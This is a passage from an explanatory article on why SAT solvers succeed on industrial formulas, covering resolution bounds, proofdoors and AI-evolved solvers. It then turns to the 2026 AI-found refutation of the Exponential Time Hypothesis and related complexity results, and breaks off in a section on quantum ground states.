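On longer runs, solvers sometimes restart, dropping all their current decisions but keeping the learned clauses. They also keep a record of which variables appeared in recent conflicts and use it to choose the next decision. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, compared restart policies on 2,145 formulas from a tool that searches software for bugs. A solver that restarted after every conflict needed an average of 50,470 conflicts and 6.1 seconds, while the same solver without restarts needed 256,046 conflicts and 18.1 seconds. Zulkoski and colleagues do not expect such frequent restarts to be best for every kind of formula.

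### Results from the SAT Competition

The SAT Competition has compared solvers in most years since 2002. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 solvers entered the main track, which had 400 formulas and a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327. An answer of "unsatisfiable" counted only if the solver also produced a proof that a separate program could check. Some formulas were so large that solvers running on machines with 30 gigabytes of memory ran out while reading them in.

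These scores are a poor guide to how often solvers succeed in everyday use, because the organisers look for formulas that separate good solvers from very good ones. The 2026 rules of the SAT Competition require each team in the main track to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten must take the old solver MiniSat more than a minute but the team's own solver less than an hour.

The Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, whose solver Mallob won the parallel track in 2026, gives that year's figures in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The best sequential solver solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Mallob solved 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. The 32-core runs could use about six times as much processor time per formula as the sequential runs, and they solved 24 more. The 800-core runs could use five times as much as the 32-core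 runs but solved only one more, so extra hardware mostly made the answers arrive sooner.

### Resolution and the limits of CDCL

The step that produced H from D and E is an example of resolution. Resolution takes one clause that contains v and another that contains "not v", and combines all their other entries into a new clause. A resolution refutation is a series of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which no setting can satisfy. For the formula above, D and E give H, F and G give I, H and I give "not q", A and B give "q", and these last two clauses give the empty clause.

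Mull, Fremont and Seshia explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that whenever a CDCL solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, the clauses it learned form a resolution refutation. The length of the shortest refutation is therefore a lower bound on the solver's running time, however well it chooses variables or times its restarts.

This minimum holds whether or not P = NP. If P = NP, some fast algorithm for SAT exists, but it isn't CDCL. In March 2026, Singh and colleagues still cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case, as an open conjecture. Its refutation in October removed one reason to expect every SAT algorithm to be slow. The bounds on resolution still hold because they are theorems about one proof system.

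Armin Haken proved the first exponential bound for unrestricted resolution in 1985, using the pigeonhole principle that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes. His formula has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Some clauses give every pigeon at least one hole, and others stop two pigeons from sharing. With ten holes there are only 110 variables and 561 clauses. A person can see at once, by counting, that the formula has no solution. Resolution has no rule for counting, and Haken showed that the length of its shortest refutations grows exponentially with the number of holes.

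CDCL is slow on most random unsatisfiable formulas, not just on unusual ones like pigeonhole formulas. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. Like Haken's theorem, their proof relies on no unproven assumption.

Even when a short refutation exists, it may be hard to find. In 2020, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller published a proof that it is NP-hard to find a resolution refutation at most polynomially longer than the shortest one. So if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a short resolution refutation when one exists.

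Solver developers can get around Haken's bound by adding a technique that goes beyond resolution. The pigeons in the pigeonhole formula are interchangeable, so a program can make the formula easy by adding clauses that fix their order and remove arrangements that differ only by swapping pigeons. The 2026 winner of the main track combined the CDCL solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that looks for such symmetries. According to SAtRes, Mallob also used Satsuma that year.

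A CDCL solver that quickly shows a formula is unsatisfiable has produced a short refutation of it. These results narrow the question to why engineers' formulas often have short refutations, when random formulas almost never do, and why solvers often find them, even though the search is NP-hard in general.

### Treewidth, backdoors, communities and merges

Most proposed explanations rely on some structure that industrial formulas have and random ones lack. Several start from a network with one point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause.

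Treewidth measures how far this network is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. If the treewidth is small, an algorithm can split the formula into overlapping pieces and work through them in order. The time this takes grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the formula's length. However, some industrial formulas have large treewidth and are still easy to solve. The methods that exploit small treewidth also work differently from CDCL, so their speed would not explain why CDCL is fast.

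Sources disagree about the treewidth of bounded model checking formulas. Singh and colleagues use them as an example of large-width formulas that are easy for solvers. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes their width as small. Both can be right, because the width does not keep growing with the number of steps, but it can be large from the start if the circuit is complicated.

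A backdoor is a small set of variables that, once set, can let propagation settle the rest of the formula. In a strong backdoor, every setting of those variables lets propagation settle the formula. In a weak backdoor, at least one setting leads by propagation to a solution. With a strong backdoor of 20 variables, a solver would need to try at most about a million settings. Earlier work that Zulkoski and colleagues review found that many satisfiable industrial formulas have weak backdoors of around 1% of their variables. In a formula with a million variables, that would be 10,000 variables, too many to try every setting. Zulkoski and colleagues thought it infeasible to compute any useful estimate of the size of strong backdoors.

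They also defined a kind of backdoor that allows for learned clauses and restarts. It is a set of variables such that a CDCL solver can solve the formula by making decisions on those variables alone. The smallest such sets they found contained 35% of the variables on average in industrial formulas and 64% in random ones. Even 35% is far too many for small backdoors to explain why solvers are fast on industrial formulas.

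A formula has community structure when its variables fall into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure, modularity, compares the share of links inside groups with the share expected by chance. It is close to 1 when the groups are nearly separate. In the same study, industrial formulas averaged 0.75 and random ones 0.14.

Mull and colleagues showed that SAT remains NP-hard even when restricted to highly modular formulas. One can take any SAT formula, add a new variable x, and add the clause "x or y or z" for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so they don't change whether the formula has a solution, but every variable now shares a clause with every other. One then makes 100 copies of this formula, each with its own variables. The copies are separate communities, so the modularity is at least 0.99,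 yet the whole collection has a solution exactly when the original formula does.

They also studied random formulas with built-in communities, which other researchers had proposed as a model of industrial formulas. When the n variables form fewer than about n^(1/10) communities, unsatisfiable formulas of this kind almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. The theorem covers few practical cases, since n^(1/10) is only about four for a million variables, but their experiments suggest that the formulas stay hard with many more communities.

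Li and colleagues tried to repair the idea by repeatedly splitting each community into smaller ones. This rules out the simplest counterexamples, because a hard random formula no longer fits inside a small community. In formulas they generated, enlarging the smallest communities from 15 to 20 variables raised the solving time from 5 seconds to more than 5,000. They could not prove that good hierarchical structure guarantees short refutations. For several combinations of their measures, they found formulas that score well but whose shortest refutations grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's size.

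Mergeability is a property of the clauses themselves. When resolution combines two clauses, it keeps only one copy of any entry they share. D and E above have three entries each and share "not q" and "not t", so combining them gives a clause with two entries instead of the four it would have if they shared none. Shorter clauses rule out more settings, so formulas with many possible merges might be easier to solve. Li and colleagues found mergeability among the five best predictors of solving time, but Singh and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether industrial formulas consistently have high mergeability.

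### How well structure predicts solving time

Zulkoski and colleagues tested most of these ideas together on about 7,000 formulas. For each measure, they fitted a statistical model that also included the numbers of variables and clauses, and recorded its adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in the logarithm of solving time that the model accounts for.

| Measures in the model | Industrial formulas | Formulas from one bug-finding tool |
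|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses only | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Treewidth | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Community structure | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Variables with the same value in every solution | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Best mix of five measures | 0.29 | 0.93 |

For industrial formulas from many sources, no single measure accounts for as much as a fifth of the variation, and the best combination accounts for less than a third. The values in the right-hand column are much higher, but those formulas all come from one program, and size alone gives 0.84. The rows are not strictly comparable because many of the measures are too hard to compute for every formula, so the number of industrial formulas behind each figure ranges from 218 to 1,237.

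Li and colleagues later reached an R² of 0.83 with their hierarchical measures, on formulas that ranged from hardware verification to random 3-SAT. Their model did worst on formulas from cryptography, where R² was 0.48. Before fitting the model, they removed every formula that timed out or finished at once, which left 1,880, so the score does not show whether the model can identify the hardest and easiest formulas. Predicting difficulty well also does not explain it, and none of this work proves that a formula with the right values must be easy for CDCL.

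### Proofdoors

Solvers usually seem to work on one part of a formula, learn some clauses about it, and move on, rarely coming back. Singh and colleagues formalized this pattern as a proofdoor, which splits an unsatisfiable formula into an ordered sequence of chunks, with a short summary between each chunk and the next.

Each summary is a list of clauses that logicians call an interpolant. It must use only variables that appear both before and after the cut, follow from the latest chunk together with the previous summary, and contradict the chunks still to come. Once a solver has the summary, it can discard everything before the cut.

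The seven-clause formula above has a proofdoor with three chunks. The first chunk is A, B and C. Its summary is "q", which follows from A and B. The second chunk is D and E. Together with "q", they imply "not t", which is the second summary. The third chunk is F and G, which cannot both hold when t is false.

The main theorem is that a formula with a proofdoor has a resolution refutation of size O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c), where the O allows for a constant factor and the symbols have these meanings:

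- n is the number of variables in the formula.
- k is the number of chunks.
- c is the largest number of clauses in any summary.
- w is the largest pathwidth of any chunk. Pathwidth is similar to treewidth but measures how far a network is from being a simple line of points.
- s is the largest number of clauses from one summary that any single clause of the next summary depends on.

The proof builds the summaries one clause at a time. To derive a clause, we assume that all its entries are false. The current chunk, together with at most s clauses from the previous summary, then has no solution. This formula has pathwidth at most w + s, so by an earlier theorem it has a refutation of size at most about n · 3^(w+s). Removing the assumption turns the refutation into a derivation of the clause. There are k chunks and at most c clauses per summary, which gives the factors k and c in the bound.

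Only w and s appear in the exponent. If both are 5, 3^(w+s) is 59,049 however long the formula is. Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor small if w and s grow no faster than log n, and c and k no faster than n. The bound is then polynomial in n. A CDCL solver can also find the refutation in polynomial time, but only an idealised one that always picks the right variable and value, restarts after every conflict and never deletes a learned clause.

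Their main example is checking that a circuit for adding floating-point numbers gives the same result for a + b as for b + a. The formula describes two copies of the circuit, one with its inputs swapped, and requires their outputs to differ in at least one bit, so it has no solution if the circuit is correct. The formula as a whole has large pathwidth, so the older theorems about width do not help.

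The chunks follow the circuit as it compares the exponents, shifts the smaller number into line, adds, and rounds. Each summary equates the values on certain wires in one copy with those on the matching wires in the other. For example, if the copies agree on two input bits and the carry, they also agree on the sum bit and the next carry. Each new equality follows from only a few earlier ones, so w and s stay constant while c and k grow in proportion to the number of bits. The proof covers a simplified adder that takes only positive numbers in standard form.

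The size of the summaries depends heavily on where one cuts the formula. In the similar check that xy = yx for n-bit whole numbers, one could separate one entire multiplier from the rest of the formula. Singh and colleagues prove that any summary across this cut needs at least 2ⁿ clauses. But the same formula has a small proofdoor if one works through both multipliers together, a few columns of digits at a time.

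Finding a good set of cuts is not easy either. Even when the chunks are already chosen, it is NP-hard to decide whether they admit a proofdoor with given values of c, w, s and k. Singh and colleagues also show that no test can recognise every family of easy formulas. They imagine a program that prints trivially false formulas while another program runs, and pigeonhole formulas once it stops. Deciding whether the formulas always have short refutations would require deciding whether the other program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in general.

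### Scaling and scrambling experiments

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested the theory on 766 hardware designs. They expressed each design as 100 bounded model checking formulas, one for each number of steps from 1 to 100, and timed the CDCL solver CaDiCaL as the number of steps grew. They turned off its extra simplification methods to measure CDCL alone. The best-fitting curve for solving time was linear for 333 designs, a higher-degree polynomial for 268 and exponential for 148. The other 17 had too few results to classify. Clause learning makes a difference, since an older kind of solver without it gave 169 linear and 236 exponential designs.

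Industrial formulas are therefore not uniformly easy. Almost a fifth of these designs showed exponential growth over the range tested, although the same tool generated all the formulas and nothing obvious in their text set them apart. Neither the ratio of clauses to variables, nor treewidth, nor modularity separated the linear designs from the exponential ones.

Proofdoors did better. On the linear designs, the summaries usually stayed the same size however many steps the formula covered. On most of the exponential designs that the researchers could measure, the summaries grew exponentially. For one design, 6s54, solving time grows exponentially for odd numbers of steps but only linearly for even numbers, and the size of its summaries follows the same pattern.

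The researchers also checked whether the solver's learned clauses served the same purpose as the summaries, in the right order. Using summaries from a standard extraction tool, they found a perfect match on 102 of the 133 linear designs for which the check finished, and on 7 of 18 exponential ones. With the strongest possible summaries, they found a perfect match on 41 of 48 linear designs and 3 of 4 exponential ones. These comparisons are shaky because the check timed out on most of the exponential designs. In addition, the extraction tool builds its summaries from a refutation, so a formula with only long refutations will tend to get large summaries. Zhang, Xia and colleagues argue that large proofdoors probably cause both the slow solving and the timeouts, which is plausible, but their data cannot rule out other causes.

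The researchers also scrambled formulas from the linear designs by shuffling the order of the clauses and of the entries within each clause, and occasionally swapping the meanings of true and false for a variable. Solving time rose by 738% on average. Among the 184 scrambled designs with enough data, summaries still grew linearly for 27.7%, now grew exponentially for another 27.7%, and fitted neither curve for the rest.

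Scrambling a formula does not change its logic. If the formula had a small proofdoor before, it still has one afterwards, but the solver is worse at finding it. So a small proofdoor cannot fully explain why a formula is easy. Part of the speed seems to come from the order in which engineers' tools write the formula, which leads the solver through the circuit one step at a time. The theory does not cover this, because its idealised solver always makes the right choices. The theory also applies only to unsatisfiable formulas, and so far researchers have tested it mainly on hardware verification.

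### Solvers written by AI agents

Solver developers have made most of their progress by adjusting the rules for choosing variables, deleting clauses and restarting. AI agents can now do this work too. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which language models rewrite entire solvers.

SATLUTION started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code, which ran to tens of thousands of lines. The system tested the new solver on that competition's 400 formulas, using 800 processor nodes, and passed the results back to the models. SAT suits this approach because a program can check every answer, either by substituting the solution into the formula or by checking a proof that no solution exists. Over 70 cycles, the tests caught 11 versions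 that crashed on some formulas, 4 that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and 9 that were much slower than before.

The models relied on some human expertise. People wrote the initial rules for planning, programming and testing, and agents without those rules did consistently worse.

Yu and colleagues then ran the best versions on the 2025 competition formulas, which had not been used in the process. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400. On the same machines, the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331, slightly more than in the competition. SATLUTION was not an official entrant, but its lead of 13 formulas over the winner is larger than the winner's official lead of 6 over the runner-up. This is still an improvement within an existing method, CDCL. A faster CDCL solver still needs exponential time on pigeonhole formulas unless a person or an agent adds a technique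 that goes beyond resolution.

AutoSAT (Sun et al., 2026) has language models rewrite only the solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide its choices. It beat MiniSat, including versions with tuned settings, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, and beat the much stronger Kissat on 4.

For 2026 the competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers run on the same formulas under the same limits as the others, and they can win their own awards but not the regular prizes.

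## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation in 2026

The lower bounds on resolution limit CDCL solvers but leave open whether a different method could do better. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was a claim about every possible method. Theorists used it for 27 years to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithm. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that proves it false.

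ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if the best algorithm took 2^(√n) steps. For 10,000 variables and c = 0.1, 2^(cn) is 2^1000, while 2^(√n) is only 2^100.

The strong version, SETH, is about k-SAT, where each clause has k entries. It is the hypothesis that for every ε above 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Under SETH, any algorithm's advantage over trying all 2ⁿ settings shrinks to nothing as clauses get longer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that SETH implies ETH, so an algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes SETH.

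### Why theorists believed it

A program can easily do somewhat better than trying every setting. To satisfy the clause "x or y or z", it needs to consider only three cases: x is true; x is false and y is true; or x and y are false and z is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables, so the time T(n) is at most about T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), which grows like 1.84ⁿ. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a more careful version from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. By 2019 the record was 1.307ⁿ, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019). For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every setting.

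All these improvements lowered the base of the exponential, but the exponent stayed proportional to n. Longer clauses also reduced the gains, as SETH predicts. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, gives the running time of one leading k-SAT algorithm as 2^(n − n/k). Its exponent is about 0.67n for 3-SAT but 0.99n for 100-SAT.

Two years before the refutation, Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, wrote notes on why he believed ETH. He published them in the post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and he thought none existed. He had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He wished for a similar theorem to support ETH but doubted that anyone would find one.

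### What they built on it

Theorists used reductions from 3-SAT to extend ETH's lower bound to other problems. A 3-SAT formula with n variables can have around n³ clauses, and a reduction usually produces an instance whose size depends on both numbers, which can weaken the bound. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane solved this with the sparsification lemma, which splits any 3-SAT formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas, for any chosen ε above 0. The original has a solution exactly when at least one of the new formulas does, and each new formula has a number of clauses proportional to n. A reduction that enlarges these formulas by only a constant factor therefore carries the full exponential bound over to the new problem.

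One such problem is Clique, the search for a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another, like the 300 mutual friends on Facebook. If ETH is true, finding the largest such group among n points takes 2^(cn) steps for some c above 0, and finding a group of a given size k takes n raised to a power proportional to k. Trying every group of k points would then be close to the best possible method for finding one of that size.

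SETH gave lower bounds for problems that are already in P. In the orthogonal vectors problem, the input is a collection of N lists of zeros and ones, and the question is whether two of them never have a 1 in the same place. Comparing every pair takes about N² comparisons. To see the connection with SAT, take the four-clause formula from the first section:

- A: x or y or z
- B: not x or not y or z
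- C: not x or y or not z
- D: x or not y or not z

We split the variables into two halves, with x in one and y and z in the other. For each setting of a half, we write a list with one entry per clause, 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Setting x to true satisfies A and D, which gives 0110. Setting y and z to false satisfies B, C and D, which gives 1000. No clause has a 1 in both lists, so the two settings together satisfy every clause.

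With n variables split evenly, each half has 2^(n/2) settings, so N is about 2^(n/2). An algorithm that took N^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, however long the clauses are, which would contradict SETH. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used SETH to prove a similar bound for edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for two strings of length n. In 2016, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that assumptions such as SETH pointed to the "extreme hardness" of improving on this.

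### The algorithms of October 2026

OpenAI announced its refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own within about a day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

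For formulas with n variables, both algorithms take at most

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor, where the O allows for a constant. They work for k-SAT with any fixed k, and they count the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists. The exponent divided by n shrinks to zero as n grows. Theorists write such a running time as 2^(o(n)), and it eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every constant c above 0.

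OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. Szeider checked what it proves in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it states the intended result correctly and still refutes ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Kintali's version gives a 2^(εn) algorithm for each fixed ε above 0, which is enough to refute ETH because ETH requires a constant c above 0 such that no algorithm runs faster than 2^(cn). A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

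### How Anthropic's algorithm works

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reduces the method to a single counting problem. The clauses are divided into K groups, and each pair of groups shares a string of bits that records the values of the variables they have in common. A variable that appears in more than two groups gets extra copies. Each group also has a table, which in the simplest case contains a 1 for every choice of the group's bits that satisfies its clauses and a 0 for every other choice. For any choice of all the strings, the product of the matching table entries is 1 if the whole formula holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of these products over all choices is the number of solutions.

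If the strings contain S bits in total, trying every choice takes 2^S steps. An older method merges groups one pair at a time and sums over the bits they share, but the merged tables become so large that the time for large K is still about 2^(4S/9). This is too slow for 3-SAT because S is much larger than n. Majdoddin estimates that beating the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT needs an exponent of around S/10,000.

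The new algorithm makes merging cheaper by rewriting the condition that two groups agree on their shared bits. For a single bit, which one group calls a and the other calls b, the expression

½ × (1 + (−1)^a × (−1)^b)

equals 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. It is a sum of two terms, and in each term the part that depends on a is separate from the part that depends on b, so the groups can be handled independently. Doing this for every bit would save nothing, because each extra bit doubles the number of terms. Anthropic's algorithm instead rewrites the conditions on a whole set of strings at once. The result is a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which has its own cheap order for merging the groups.

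The algorithm then applies the same idea to the merged groups. Each further level of this recursion squares the number of groups, K, and divides the exponent per bit by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K), which gives the √(log n) in the bound. The log log n comes from the sparsification step. Ten levels divide the exponent by only 32, but they raise the number of groups from 4 to 2^2048. Since every group must contain clauses, the formula has to be enormous before the savings become large.

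### How large a formula has to be

The table shows how slowly the exponent falls relative to n. It uses base-2 logarithms and sets the hidden constant to 1, which greatly overstates the new algorithms' speed.

| Number of variables n | Exponent divided by n |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 10^80 | 0.49 |
| 10^169 | 0.39 |
| 10^1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10^10,000 | 0.08 |

Trying every setting has a value of 1 on this scale, and the 1.307ⁿ algorithm about 0.386. Even with these generous assumptions, the new bound would not beat the older algorithm until n reached about 10^169, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80).

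With the real constants, the crossover comes at a much larger formula size. Majdoddin first considered counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. Anthropic's bound as published beats the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^33858 clauses, a number with more than 10,000 digits. He lowered this to about 2^420 by tightening the analysis and changing some steps. For general 3-SAT, his estimate of the crossover fell from 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). Szeider found that the OpenAI algorithm that achieves the stated bound tries every setting when a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. It is therefore slower than the methods of 1985 on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

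In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithms "will ever beat" CDCL on practical SAT problems, though he gives no proof. Majdoddin lends this some support by proving that a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's offers no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, and a future one might be too. But any competitor would also have to match CDCL's speed on industrial formulas, which comes from features of those formulas that the new algorithms don't use.

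The refutation disproved a lower bound that most theorists had believed, but it did not make any solver faster. An industrial formula that took CDCL a second in September 2026 still takes a second, and a random formula that no solver could handle is no easier than before. ETH was a claim about how running time grows in the worst case. It did not explain which formulas people could solve, so its refutation changed little in practice.

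### What falls and what stands

Theorems that begin "if ETH is true" are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to believe their conclusions. Fortnow points out that the refutation does not make those conclusions false. For example, it gives no faster algorithm for edit distance, because Backurs and Indyk's reduction turns SAT into edit distance, not edit distance into SAT.

Some of the conclusions are false, though. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms also work for any problem that reduces to 3-SAT without adding too many variables. One is Independent Set, the search for the largest group of points with no links between them. Removing every link and linking every pair that had none turns this problem into Clique, so Clique does not need 2^(cn) steps either. The refutation removes the support for the separate bound on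 finding groups of a given size k, but does not disprove it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) bases such bounds on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which means, in effect, that no algorithm can find groups of every size k in a time that is some function of k multiplied by one fixed power of n.

The new algorithms do not help when a reduction adds many variables. Suppose the chosen points must also form a single connected piece. One natural formula records, for each point, a neighbour that leads back towards a common starting point, which takes about log n bits per point. With 1,000 points, this means around 10,000 variables instead of 1,000. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of only about √(log n)/log log n, which does not make up for the extra factor of log n in the number of variables. Fortnow says that, for similar reasons, they give nothing new for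 subset sum (whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target) or the travelling salesman problem. The best algorithms for these still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps.

P versus NP is also unaffected, because the new running time grows much faster than any polynomial. Even a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, much faster than either algorithm.

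Theorists have already found a replacement for ETH that works for many purposes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. An equivalent form of SH is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent, n log log n / √(log n), is larger than even n^0.99 when n is large.

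Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the lower bounds that followed from ETH hold in almost the same form under SH. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of another problem, with size at most about s^b, then under SH that problem cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps for any ε > 0, where L is the size of the instance. For example, the standard reduction to finding a round trip through every point of a network whose links do not cross roughly squares the size. For a network with n points, ETH implied that the search takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0, and SH still rules out a search in 2^(n^0.49) steps.

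SH cannot recover bounds that depend on constant or logarithmic factors in the exponent, including most of those built on SETH. But a version of SETH that allows clauses of any length survives. The construction for orthogonal vectors works with such clauses, so it still gives a conditional bound for lists with many entries.

The evidence for SH, like that for ETH, is mostly that nobody has found a faster algorithm. Majdoddin also proves that one restricted family of algorithms related to Anthropic's cannot refute SH. SH is safer to assume than ETH because it is a weaker claim.

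### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other widely used assumptions, about the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths problems, had been refuted earlier in October. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. A program can sort the list and then, for each number, move inwards from both ends to look for two others that complete the sum, which takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of n places. The textbook method tries each place in turn as a stopover for every pair, which takes about n³ steps. Theorists had believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and had used this to argue that many other problems had no faster algorithms either.

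In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) built on a proof by an Anthropic model to lower the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Both results use the same method, which computes selected entries of a matrix product faster than computing each one separately. Combined with known reductions, these results also disprove several related hypotheses.

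The improvements are tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps on a billion numbers and would halve them only on about 2^1250 numbers. The new shortest-paths algorithm would halve them only with about 2^2000 places. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with the claim that no algorithm can beat n^1.5 steps, and keeping that claim until an AI finds a slightly faster algorithm.

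### Hardness results that gained support

The fourth assumption on Gasarch's list, Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture about unique games, turned out to be true. In a unique game, we give each point of a network one of k labels, and each link has a rule under which every label at one end allows exactly one label at the other. If all the rules can hold together, we can easily find suitable labels by trying each label for one point and following the rules along the links. This method fails when even a few rules must be broken. Khot conjectured that for every δ above 0, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell networks where at least a share 1 − δ of the rules can hold from those where at most a share δ can.

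The Unique Games Conjecture mattered because theorists had used it to work out exactly how well efficient algorithms can approximate many problems. One of these is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An efficient algorithm from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in October 2026, so ruling out a better efficient algorithm now requires only the assumption that P ≠ NP.

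Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the proof is formalised in Lean. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, as her husband reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also noticed that the paper proves the limits for Max Cut and many similar problems directly, without going through unique games.

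Matrix multiplication got both a faster algorithm and a matching lower bound within two months. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications, and by August 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, and in late November proved, with no unproved assumption, that any scheme using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch writes that he had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal. The theorem does not cover programs that work on individual bits, and the best exponent for those is still unknown.

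## Ground states of molecules and materials

Finding the lowest energy of a spin glass is like violating as few clauses of a formula as possible, and finding the lowest energy of a quantum system is a similar problem. The ground state of a molecule or material is its state of lowest total energy, and chemists often need it to work out how a molecule reacts. Estimating this energy is probably hard in the worst case, even for a quantum computer, but chemists do it every day on ordinary computers. In January 2026 a team did so for a molecule that had been for nearly a decade the standard example of one thought to need a quantum computer.

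### The local Hamiltonian problem

A spin is a quantum object that is found to point either up or down when measured. A group of 100 spins has 2^100 possible arrangements, and its quantum state gives each one a number, called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of finding that arrangement. One can get every amplitude by describing each spin separately and multiplying the results, but only if the spins are not entangled.

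A Hamiltonian is the rule that determines a system's energy. It is local if it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles. In a standard model of magnets, for example, each pair of neighbouring spins has lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions. Without entanglement, the lowest energy of a pair is −1 in suitable units, but an entangled pair can reach −3. Three spins in a row form two such pairs, but their lowest energy is −4 rather than −6 because the middle spin cannot be fully entangled with both neighbours.

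In the local Hamiltonian problem, the input is a list of terms and two numbers, a and b. The question is whether the ground-state energy is at most a or at least b, given that one of these is true. The difference between a and b may shrink as the number of particles n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in n.

This problem is in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. A yes-or-no problem is in QMA if a quantum computer, given a suitable quantum state as evidence, can check a yes-answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Here the evidence is the ground state, whose energy the computer can measure.

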